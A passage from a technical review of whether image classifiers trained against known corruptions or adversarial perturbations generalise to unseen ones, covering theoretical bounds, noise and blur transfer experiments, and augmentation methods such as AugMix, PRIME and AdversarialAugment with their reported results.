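The distance guarantee becomes more useful when distance refers to what the network computes instead of to pixels. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split a classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a top-level classifier $g$, which turns these numbers into category scores. The developers train against a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a larger target threat model $T$, which contains everything in $S$ and more. The *variation* of the features over a threat model $N$ is

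$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{p,\,q\,\in\,N(x)}\lVert h(p)-h(q)\rVert\Big]$$

In words, it is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. The bound is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, $\rho$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the scores, and $\sigma$ is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the features. The proof is similar to the distance argument. The two worst-case pictures both lie in $T$, so the distance between their features is at most the variation, and multiplying that distance by $\rho\sigma$ bounds the difference in loss. A tighter version uses the feature distance from each target picture to the nearest source picture. This gives the $L$ times $d$ guarantee again, averaged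 over photographs.

But developers can't calculate $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an *expansion function* $s$, with $s(0)=0$, for which $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ holds for every feature extractor $h$ the training could produce. Reducing the variation over known attacks then lowers the upper bound on the variation over unknown ones.

The whole argument depends on this assumption, which can fail. If $S$ contains only the clean picture, every network has zero variation over $S$ and may have any amount over $T$. The assumption also fails in the two-feature example, because a model that ignores colour has zero variation under colour changes but can still vary greatly under shape changes. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between the usual size-limited threat models, provided the extractor isn't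 vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. They do not prove this for neural networks.

The bound suggests adding the source variation to the adversarial training loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments $h$ was the whole network, so the penalty applied directly to the category scores. The table gives accuracy under attack for one type of network, ResNet-18. Some models were trained against changes with a total size of up to 0.5, and others against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. ImageNette is a ten-category part of ImageNet.

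| Training | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Plus pixel-shifting attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total size | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total size | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, per value | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, per value | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette, per value | No | 80.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
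| ImageNette, per value | Yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |

The pixel-shifting attack moves parts of the picture slightly instead of changing their brightness. A picture counts in the last column only if the model withstands every attack, including recolouring and larger versions of the size-limited changes. Accuracy did improve on attacks outside the training, and for CIFAR-10 the gains held up over three repeated runs. But the final accuracies are low, and one model lost ten points of clean accuracy. Training directly on all the test attacks reached 27.2% on CIFAR-10, more than twice what the penalty achieved, so knowing the attacks still helped a lot.

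The bound predicts the true loss poorly. Dai and colleagues estimated a straight-line expansion function from 315 saved networks and used it to predict the loss under new attacks. When they doubled the allowed change per pixel value, the predicted loss for a network trained without the penalty was 12.85 and the true loss was 2.44. (Assigning all ten categories equal probability gives a loss of 2.3.) With the penalty, the prediction was 3.64 and the true loss was 1.76. In two of the twelve comparisons the true loss was higher than the prediction, so an expansion function estimated this way doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the loss.

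A follow-up, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), drops the requirement that the new attacks include the old ones. It shows that the gap between the losses under any two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a small allowance for sampling error. Each distance is how far one of the attacks can move the category scores from their clean values. The bound assumes nothing about how the attacks are related, but training can directly reduce the distance only for the known attack. Expecting the distance for the unknown attack to shrink too requires an assumption about how the two are related.

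It often did shrink in practice. For a larger CIFAR-10 network trained against size-limited changes, penalising the distance raised accuracy under the pixel-shifting attack from 2.1% to 48.2%, and under recolouring from 44.9% to 65.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. In a wider test with twelve attacks and a weaker penalty, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy fell slightly on three of the attacks, and the network classified only 5.9% of pictures correctly under all twelve. Dai and colleagues also tried penalising the change in scores under plain random noise, much as Bishop's result would suggest. Average accuracy on the twelve attacks was about the same, at 49.2%, but accuracy on the attack used in training was about three points lower.

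### Flat minima

The penalties above act on a network's response to changes in its input. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, explain transfer by the network's response to changes in its parameters. At a flat minimum, the training loss is low and stays low if all the parameters change slightly. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

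The link between inputs and parameters is easiest to see in a model that multiplies one input by one weight. Raising the input by 1% has exactly the same effect as raising the weight by 1%. Yoo and Yoon extend this to networks by treating them as approximately linear for small changes. If augmentation fills a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every training picture, and the network has zero loss throughout these balls, then its loss also stays at zero when the parameters move by up to

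$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma^x_{\min}}{\sigma^\theta_{\max}}$$

The numerator is the network's smallest sensitivity to its input, and the denominator is its largest sensitivity to its parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the measured values were 0.20 and 52.56. A ball of radius 1 around each picture therefore guarantees flatness only out to a radius of about 0.004.

The theorem compares the *least* flat solution that each kind of training allows. Without augmentation, this solution could be a contrived network that is right on the exact training pictures and wrong everywhere else. The theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a network.

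The deployment loss is then at most the loss on the augmented training data, plus a term that shrinks as the flat region grows, plus half of a divergence between the clean and deployment distributions. This last term is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If every deployment picture is foggy and no clean one is, the event "the picture is foggy" has probability 1 in deployment and 0 in training, so the term equals 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case. Augmentation doesn't reduce the divergence. The theorem covers any kind of shift, but it is informative only if the distribution of unspecified pictures largely overlaps with the clean one.

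The condition on augmentation is also demanding. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, and a method that varies a few dozen random settings can't fill a ball in that many dimensions. Yoo and Yoon tested a looser version, the share of altered pictures that land close to the original. They compared five augmentation methods on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version:

| Augmentation | Within 0.5 of original | Sharpness (lower is flatter) | Error on corruptions | Clean accuracy |
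|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 8.4 | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 8.0 | 46.6% | 74.2% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 8.0 | 35.1% | 74.7% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 13.5 | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 42.8 | 70.9% | 38.8% |

AugMix blends altered copies of a picture with the original, PixMix blends in other images, RandAugment applies random editing operations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug redraw the picture with a second network. The three methods that produced more than a tiny share of their samples near the original gave flatter minima and fewer errors on corruptions, as the theory predicts. On full-size ImageNet, DeepAugment does produce nearby samples, and there it cut the error on corruptions by 12.7 points.

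However, Yoo and Yoon's results don't support their further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. Of the three successful methods, PixMix had the fewest nearby samples but the largest gain. On ImageNet, AugMix covered the neighbourhood as densely as DeepAugment did but reduced the error by only 0.03 points. The three flatness measures are also inconsistent, with one ranking DeepAugment's CIFAR-100 minimum as the flattest of all. The two methods that failed on CIFAR-100 also lost 16 and 26 points of clean accuracy, so they may have failed simply because they damaged the pictures too much for the network to learn from them.

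Two further results suggest that transfer doesn't require training samples near the original image. DeepAugment and StyleAug produce no such samples even when combined, yet the combination lowered the CIFAR-100 corruption error to 53.5%, better than either method alone or no augmentation. StyleAug also had the highest accuracy of the five on PACS, which tests whether models recognise the same objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, scoring 83.7% against 79.8% without augmentation. StyleAug changes a picture's style, so the more likely explanation for its PACS score is that its training pictures resembled the test shift.

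## Controlled experiments: train on some corruptions, test on others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a network on one type of corruption and test it on another. In some such experiments, training on one kind of noise gave no protection against another kind, but in others, noise training helped even with blur and JPEG compression.

### Blur and noise

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, compared three kinds of blur. Defocus blur averages each pixel over a disk, linear motion blur along a straight line, and camera shake along a random curved path. They took VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it (trained it briefly again) on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs. Three passes through the mixture were enough. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the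 share of test pictures whose correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

| Fine-tuned on | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 89.8% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 85.4% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Only radius 8 | 67.0% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
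| Sharp and camera shake | 87.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training on heavy defocus blur improved accuracy on camera shake about half as much as training on camera shake itself did. It slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion, probably because defocus removes fine detail in every direction and linear motion removes it in only one. Training on camera shake improved accuracy on every type of blur. Some of the 10,000 different paths in its training set must have come close to a straight line or a compact blob, so the other blurs were not very new to this network.

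The network trained only on heavily blurred pictures did far worse on the other blurs than the one also trained on sharp pictures, so leaving out the sharp pictures hurt transfer, at least for blur.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tested noise and blur, which are close to opposites because noise adds fine detail to a picture and blur removes it. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on batches that were half clean and half distorted, then scored it by its average accuracy over a range of distortion strengths, where 1.00 is perfect. On 50 ImageNet categories, noise training raised the noise score from 0.52 to 0.77 but the blur score only from 0.28 to 0.30. Blur training raised the blur score to 0.67 and lowered the noise score to 0.49. Across their four datasets, the average gain on the trained type was 0.24 for noise and 0.29 for blur, compared with about 0.02 or less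 on the other type.

A single network trained on both reached 0.77 and 0.63, so the network could learn both, but training on one didn't teach it the other. To address this, Dodge and Karam trained a specialist network for each distortion and added a small network that weights the specialists' answers. This improved the scores a little further, but it requires a specialist for every distortion the system will encounter.

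### Sixteen categories, trained from scratch

Geirhos and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, training ResNet-50 networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, with 16 categories. They trained nine networks on a single condition each, either undistorted colour pictures or one type of distortion. They trained another group on uniform noise plus one other condition, and two networks on everything except one kind of noise. For each training picture, they chose the distortion strength at random from the range used in the tests.

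The table shows some of the results. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. A high-pass filter keeps only fine edges, and phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture, which breaks up its outlines.

| Trained on | Undistorted | Low contrast | Blur | High-pass | Phase noise | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (People) | 88.5% | 47.6% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | – |
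| Undistorted | 96.7% | 13.1% | 21.1% | 18.9% | 23.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Low contrast | 50.0% | 89.4% | 29.9% | 16.4% | 31.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Blur | 86.1% | 39.8% | 92.6% | 11.9% | 46.6% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.4% | 28.6% | 10.4% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| All but uniform | 95.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 74.7% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
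| All but salt-and-pepper | 95.9% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 74.9% | 82.6% | 71.5% | 13.6% |

Each specialist easily beat people on its own distortion. In an earlier comparison, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), people identified ten breeds of dog under noise and blur much better than networks fine-tuned on those distortions did. But those networks had only 250 training photographs, 25 per breed, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had roughly 250,000. A standard network can therefore learn to handle even a severe distortion if it has enough examples.

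Training on one corruption improved accuracy on some others, but not all. Blur training doubled accuracy on phase noise and tripled it on low contrast, but reduced it on high-pass images. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2% on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. Training on more corruptions hardly helped. The two networks trained on eight conditions did well on all eight, but scored only 11.0% and 13.6% on the noise left out of their training, compared with about 80% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

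The noise specialists' results are weaker evidence than they look, because these networks also failed on undistorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues converted pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The network trained on these pictures scored under 10% on clean greyscale pictures at full contrast. A network that can't recognise a clean picture is unlikely to recognise one with unfamiliar noise. The all-but-one networks are better evidence, because they recognised clean pictures very well and still failed on the held-out noise.

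The network trained on half undistorted pictures and half uniform noise scored 97.9% on undistorted pictures and 84.6% on uniform noise, but only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. Compared with the network trained only on undistorted pictures, it gained 4 points on blur and 7.5 on phase noise, and lost 3 on high-pass pictures. It also gained 33 points on low contrast, but its noisy training pictures all had reduced contrast. The gains on blur and phase noise may not come from training on noise, because this network trained for twice as many passes, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that longer training may account for much of the improvement in this group.

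### Thirty corruptions of handwritten digits

The all-but-one test is more demanding with a longer list of corruptions. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) compiled 31 corruptions of handwritten digits and published 15 of them as a benchmark. For each of the 31, they fine-tuned a small network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on all 31 gave an average accuracy of 98.0%.

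The average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Held-out type | Clean training only | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (shifting the digit) | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Scale (resizing the digit) | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Stripe (inverting a central band) | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |
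| Mean of the 15 published types | 90.7% | 92.2% | 99.1% |

Translation gained 31 points, presumably because the other 30 types include rotating, shearing and resizing, which also move strokes around. The other 14 published types lost 0.6 points on average. Training on 30 types of corruption therefore did not make this network generally robust, and it made performance noticeably worse on some new types.

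### One kind of noise, tuned carefully

Rusak and colleagues then got much better transfer from a single corruption. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with a low learning rate, added Gaussian noise to half of each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. More than half of this gain came from the three noise types, which were the training noise and two similar to it. But accuracy on the 12 other types also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

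The next table gives accuracy for each type, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for noise that a second network learned to produce.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 59% | 66% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% | 64% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 37% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 55% |
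| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 47% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 43% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 36% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 43% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 44% |

Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so the rise from 24% to 57% contradicts the pattern that Geirhos and colleagues found. The gains on other types are largest for corruptions that destroy fine detail, such as blur, pixelation and compression. This is probably because heavy noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on coarser shapes, which also survive blurring. Training on Gaussian noise did not help with fog or low contrast, which reduce both coarse and fine differences in brightness.

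The strength of the noise mattered. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, which is harsher than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on a random mixture of the benchmark's own five strengths, from 0.08 to 0.38. It did better than the network trained at 0.5 on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but worse on the 12 non-noise types (45.2% against 47.1%). Its average gain on the four blurs was 3 points, against 7 for the stronger noise. This may partly explain why Dodge and Karam saw so little transfer from noise to blur, since they trained on a random mixture of strengths up to about 0.39.

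Training at the same corruption strength as the test is therefore good advice only when the corruption type also matches. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the level of a single corruption in training and testing, and found that accuracy at each test level was highest when the training level was about the same. When the test uses a different type of corruption, training on harsher noise than the test contains can be better.

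Speckle noise gives a cleaner test, because it isn't among the 15 benchmark types. Training on it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 46.4%, and on the non-noise types to about 45%. Transfer also occurs on images other than photographs. Rusak and colleagues raised average accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4% by training on Gaussian noise alone. This was a larger gain than Mu and Gilmer got from 30 corruptions, although the two networks and their starting accuracies differed. Half of Rusak and colleagues' gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. On ImageNet-C, the same training slightly reduced accuracy on fog, so whether training on one corruption helps with another also depends on the images.

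### Learning the worst noise

If Gaussian noise helps, noise designed to cause more mistakes might help more. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained the classifier together with the small noise-producing network, the generator, that they had used to attack it. The two have opposite aims:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

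Here $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters, $p_\phi$ for the distribution of the noise $\delta$ that it produces, and "clip" for cutting pixel values off at 0 and 1. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the maximum comes outside the average over pictures, so one noise distribution has to serve for every picture. Training goes as follows:

1. The generator receives random numbers from a bell curve and transforms them one pixel at a time. No pixel's noise can depend on its neighbours' noise. At the start, the output is ordinary Gaussian noise.
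2. A scaling step gives the noise a fixed total size of 135, about the size of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 after clipping. Without this limit the generator could win by burying the picture.
3. The generator's parameters move in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier's parameters move in the direction that lowers it. The two updates alternate.
4. Each batch is 50% clean pictures, 30% pictures with the generator's current noise, and 20% pictures with noise from earlier saved versions, so that the classifier doesn't forget noise it has already mastered.
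5. Three times per pass through the data, a new generator replaces the old one and starts from scratch, in case the old one has got stuck on a noise that no longer works.

Training with the generator made the classifier nearly twice as resistant to noise as Gaussian training did. The median size of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake rose from 39.0 to 74.8 after Gaussian training and to 136.7 after training with the generator. Yet accuracy on the 12 non-noise types was only slightly higher with the generator (47.7%) than with Gaussian training (47.1%). This suggests that plain Gaussian noise had already provided most of the robustness to other corruptions that the network could gain from noise. Without the earlier saved versions in step 4, accuracy on the non-noise types was 46.5%, below plain Gaussian training.

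Rusak and colleagues also let the generator produce noise in which pixels within a 3-by-3 block depend on one another. This noise looks more like snowflakes, and it raised accuracy on snow to 39%, from 36% with independent pixels. Accuracy across all the non-noise types was 47.0%, so the noise mainly helped with the corruption it resembled. Adding pictures repainted in the style of artworks to the training raised accuracy on the non-noise types to 50.6%, a bigger improvement than any refinement of the noise had brought.

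### Why the results conflict

Rusak and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues found no general robustness because they used "vastly higher noise severities". The two papers use different noise scales, but they can be roughly converted. The uniform noise in Geirhos and colleagues' results table ranges from −0.35 to 0.35, which gives a standard deviation of 0.20. The images have only 30% of their original contrast, so this is roughly equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.67 at full contrast. That is higher than Rusak and colleagues' best value of 0.5, but not vastly higher, although Geirhos and colleagues' training range included even stronger noise.

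A third experiment makes severity a less convincing explanation. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) fine-tuned VGG-19, a pretrained 19-layer network, on 16 categories. Some of the training pictures were clean, and others were a blend of 20% picture and 80% Gaussian noise. The same conversion again gives 0.67. The network generalised well to salt-and-pepper noise, which Jang and colleagues made using Geirhos and colleagues' method.

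| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Pretrained VGG-19 |
| Categories | 16 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Clean pictures in training | None, an eighth or half | Half | Some |
| Noise relative to picture contrast | A range that includes 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Transfer to salt-and-pepper or impulse noise | Almost none | Strong | Strong |

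Having only 16 categories can't be enough to prevent transfer, because Jang and colleagues also had 16 and still saw transfer. Clean pictures clearly mattered for blur, but their absence can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on half clean pictures and half uniform noise still scored only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

That leaves pretraining as the most obvious difference. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they started from random parameters, but they do not say how much worse. They also compare their method with an earlier one by Ford and colleagues, who trained a different architecture, InceptionV3, from scratch with noise of random strength up to 0.4. That network gained 4.0 points on the non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, while Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned network gained 4.9 with noise of strength 0.4. Transfer from noise to other corruptions therefore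 does not require pretraining when the network trains on all of ImageNet. Pretraining may matter more with a fifth of the data, or for transfer between kinds of noise.

The tests also differ in severity. Geirhos and colleagues report results at one fairly high strength per distortion, and at that strength an ordinary network performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, so a small improvement in robustness would not show up. ImageNet-C averages over five severities, including mild ones where a small improvement changes some answers. But this difference can't explain why the all-but-one networks were so far behind the specialists.

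None of these studies changed one factor of Geirhos and colleagues' design while keeping the others fixed. Rusak and colleagues varied noise strength and pretraining within their own training method, but not the share of clean pictures or the number of categories. The studies also differed in network design and the exact kind of noise. Pretraining is the best candidate explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

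Jang and colleagues also question the human comparison because, they write, Geirhos and colleagues tested the networks on the same object images used for training. This would inflate the networks' scores relative to people's, but it would also make the failures to transfer more striking, because the networks would have failed on photographs they had already learned.

### What noise training changes inside the network

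Jang and colleagues' results fit the idea that a network can learn one way to handle a family of perturbations. The researchers compared the activity that a clean picture and its noisy version produced in each layer. The disruption from Gaussian noise grew from layer to layer in the ordinary network but shrank in the noise-trained one, as it would if that network averaged over neighbouring pixels. Averaging would also explain the transfer to salt-and-pepper noise.

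Jang and colleagues also made a cloud-like noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as natural photographs. Averaging can't remove it, and training on Gaussian noise alone did not help with it. Training on the cloud-like noise alone did not help with Gaussian noise either, although one network could learn both. Training on the cloud-like noise improved accuracy on high-pass pictures but reduced it somewhat on blurred ones.

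They also tested real bad weather, using 102 web photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog and another 102 in clear conditions. A 1,000-category network trained on clean pictures and both kinds of noise did as well as the ordinary network on the clear photographs and significantly better on the bad-weather ones, mainly where people had rated the visual noise as moderate or strong. This is encouraging because the test corruptions were not generated by a program. But the cloud-like training noise may look rather like fog, and the test covered only eight types of vehicle.

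### Newer hold-out tests

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to Rusak and colleagues' results than to Geirhos and colleagues'. *AR2* (2025) describes a method for repairing a trained classifier against one corruption at a time, and tests how each repair affects the other types in CIFAR-10-C. In 96.7% of the pairings, accuracy on the other corruption stayed about the same or improved, and many corruption errors fell by more than 20%. Six of the seven harmful cases came from repairs for contrast and the other from a repair for fog, the same two types that Gaussian noise training had failed to help on ImageNet-C. Because the 96.7% includes cases with no change, it is better evidence that repairs rarely do harm than that they usually help with other corruptions.

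*PAIR* (2026) holds out types of error in a very different setting. It trains a model to judge whether an AI agent's sequence of actions is going well, even when the record contains errors such as misused tools or outdated memories. It measures the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good record above a bad one. Leaving one of the four error types out of training lowered this probability by at most 0.025 on the missing type, compared with training on all four. Leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032. These drops are far smaller than the gap of nearly 70 points between Geirhos and colleagues' all-but-one networks and their specialists. They may be small because the four types have much in common, since the model appears to use attention patterns that the types share. Two of the held-out sets also contained only 22 and 10 bad records.

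## Broad mixtures of augmentations tested on unlike corruptions

Training only on Gaussian noise gives no assurance of robustness to snow, fog or other corruptions. From 2019 onwards, several groups sought broader robustness by training on random combinations of simple image edits, so that the network rarely sees the same alteration twice. These methods greatly improved ImageNet-C scores. On corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, about half of the improvement typically remains, but the share ranges from an eighth to two thirds depending on the method.

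### AugMix

The best known of these methods comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. It uses nine basic operations. Five of them move the picture, by rotating it or by shearing or shifting it in either direction. The other four change its colours: "solarize" inverts the bright pixels, "posterize" reduces the number of colour levels, and "equalize" and "autocontrast" spread out the brightness values. For a photograph of a cockatoo, the procedure is:

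1. Make three copies and apply a random chain of one to three operations to each, at random strengths. One copy might be rotated and then posterized, while another is only shifted to the left.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to one, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and average the copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
3. Draw a random number *m* between 0 and 1 and blend the original back in with weight *m*. If *m* is 0.4, the result is 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% the three copies.
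4. Repeat all of this to get a second altered picture.

Averaging the original picture with the outputs of several short chains of operations keeps its subject visible. A single long chain would give just as much variety, but it can quickly make the picture unrecognisable.

The network then processes the original and both altered pictures, which gives three lists of category probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

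$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far each list is from their average $M$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose there are only two categories, and the network gives "cockatoo" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered pictures. The average is 0.6 and the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 0.14. If all three probabilities were 0.9, it would be zero. Only the original picture is compared with the label. The altered ones affect training solely through the penalty for disagreement.

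Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C, using a network called a Wide ResNet:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with the consistency penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random variety alone provided most of the gain. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The largest improvements were on contrast, where the corruption error fell from 79% to 58%, and motion blur, from 84% to 66%. AugMix leaves out the plain contrast operation, but its autocontrast and equalize operations also alter contrast, and its overlaid shifted copies resemble motion blur. The method therefore improved most on the corruptions that its training images probably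 resembled most.

### DeepAugment, PRIME and AdversarialAugment

Later methods also used random variety but generated it differently. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks published with a larger team, passes each picture through a network that outputs another picture, such as one that enlarges images or one that compresses and rebuilds them. It damages the network's parameters and activations with many hand-written operations, which distorts the picture in ways that nobody designed individually.

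*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) instead reduced the list to three very flexible families. The first adds to each pixel a random weighted sum of the pixels around it. The second moves pixels along a smooth random displacement field, as if the picture were printed on rubber. The third changes each colour value by a sum of random sine waves. PRIME draws from the maximum-entropy distribution, which favours particular distortions as little as possible within limits on strength and smoothness. It then chains and mixes the results much as AugMix does.

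PRIME leaves out added noise because the benchmark's rules forbid it. Yet on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the colour family alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. The sine waves in this family can go through up to 250 full cycles between black and white, so two neighbouring pixels of almost the same brightness can end up with quite different brightnesses, which looks like grain. Modas and colleagues also found that mixing filtered copies with the original produces effects like changes in brightness and contrast, and that mixing warped copies produces something like zoom blur. PRIME's training set therefore contained close imitations of several test corruptions.

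They measured this resemblance on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each in 75 corrupted versions. They made 100 augmented versions of each clean picture and found the one closest to each corrupted version in the feature space of a separate network. The average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, compared with 0.0254 for the clean picture itself. PRIME was also more accurate on ImageNet-C, at 55.0% compared with 48.3% for AugMix.

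AdversarialAugment looks for the distortions that hurt the classifier most. In Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\nu}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here $c$ is an image-to-image network with parameters $\phi$, and $\delta$ is a change to those parameters. The limit $\nu$ applies to each layer separately. A value of 0.015 worked well on CIFAR-10, limiting the change in each layer's parameters to 1.5% of their overall size. This method uses the classifier's errors to choose $\delta$, whereas DeepAugment distorts the network at random.

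On CIFAR-10-C, AdversarialAugment combined with AugMix and DeepAugment reached an error of 7.83%, a record at the time. AugMix and DeepAugment reached 7.99% without it in the same experiments, so its compute-heavy search for the worst case lowered the error by only 0.16 percentage points. The search helped much more on ImageNet images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, where it lowered the mean corruption error from 70.05% to 62.90%.

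Calian and colleagues prove that idealised versions of DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment reach the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes "corruption coverage", meaning that every corruption that can occur in deployment has some chance of occurring in training. This excludes unspecified perturbations by assumption, although an appendix relaxes it to inexact coverage. To check how realistic the assumption is, the researchers adjusted the parameters of two image-to-image networks to imitate each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the imitations averaged 0.91 for one network and 0.84 for the other, with brightness and snow the hardest to reproduce. This is a fair test of coverage for the 15 benchmark types, but the main results include no test on types chosen to be unlike them.

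### Measuring how close an augmentation comes

If these methods succeed because their training pictures resemble the test, then a measure of resemblance should predict their errors. Mintun and colleagues tested this with the activation-based measure described earlier. They take the activations $\hat f(x)$ of the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier that has seen only clean pictures with routine cropping and mirroring. Each transformation $t$, whether it is an augmentation or a corruption, becomes a point in this space:

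$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Averaging over 100 pictures removes most of what is particular to any one picture and leaves the effect of the transformation. Two transformations are similar if their points are close together, no matter how different their programs are.

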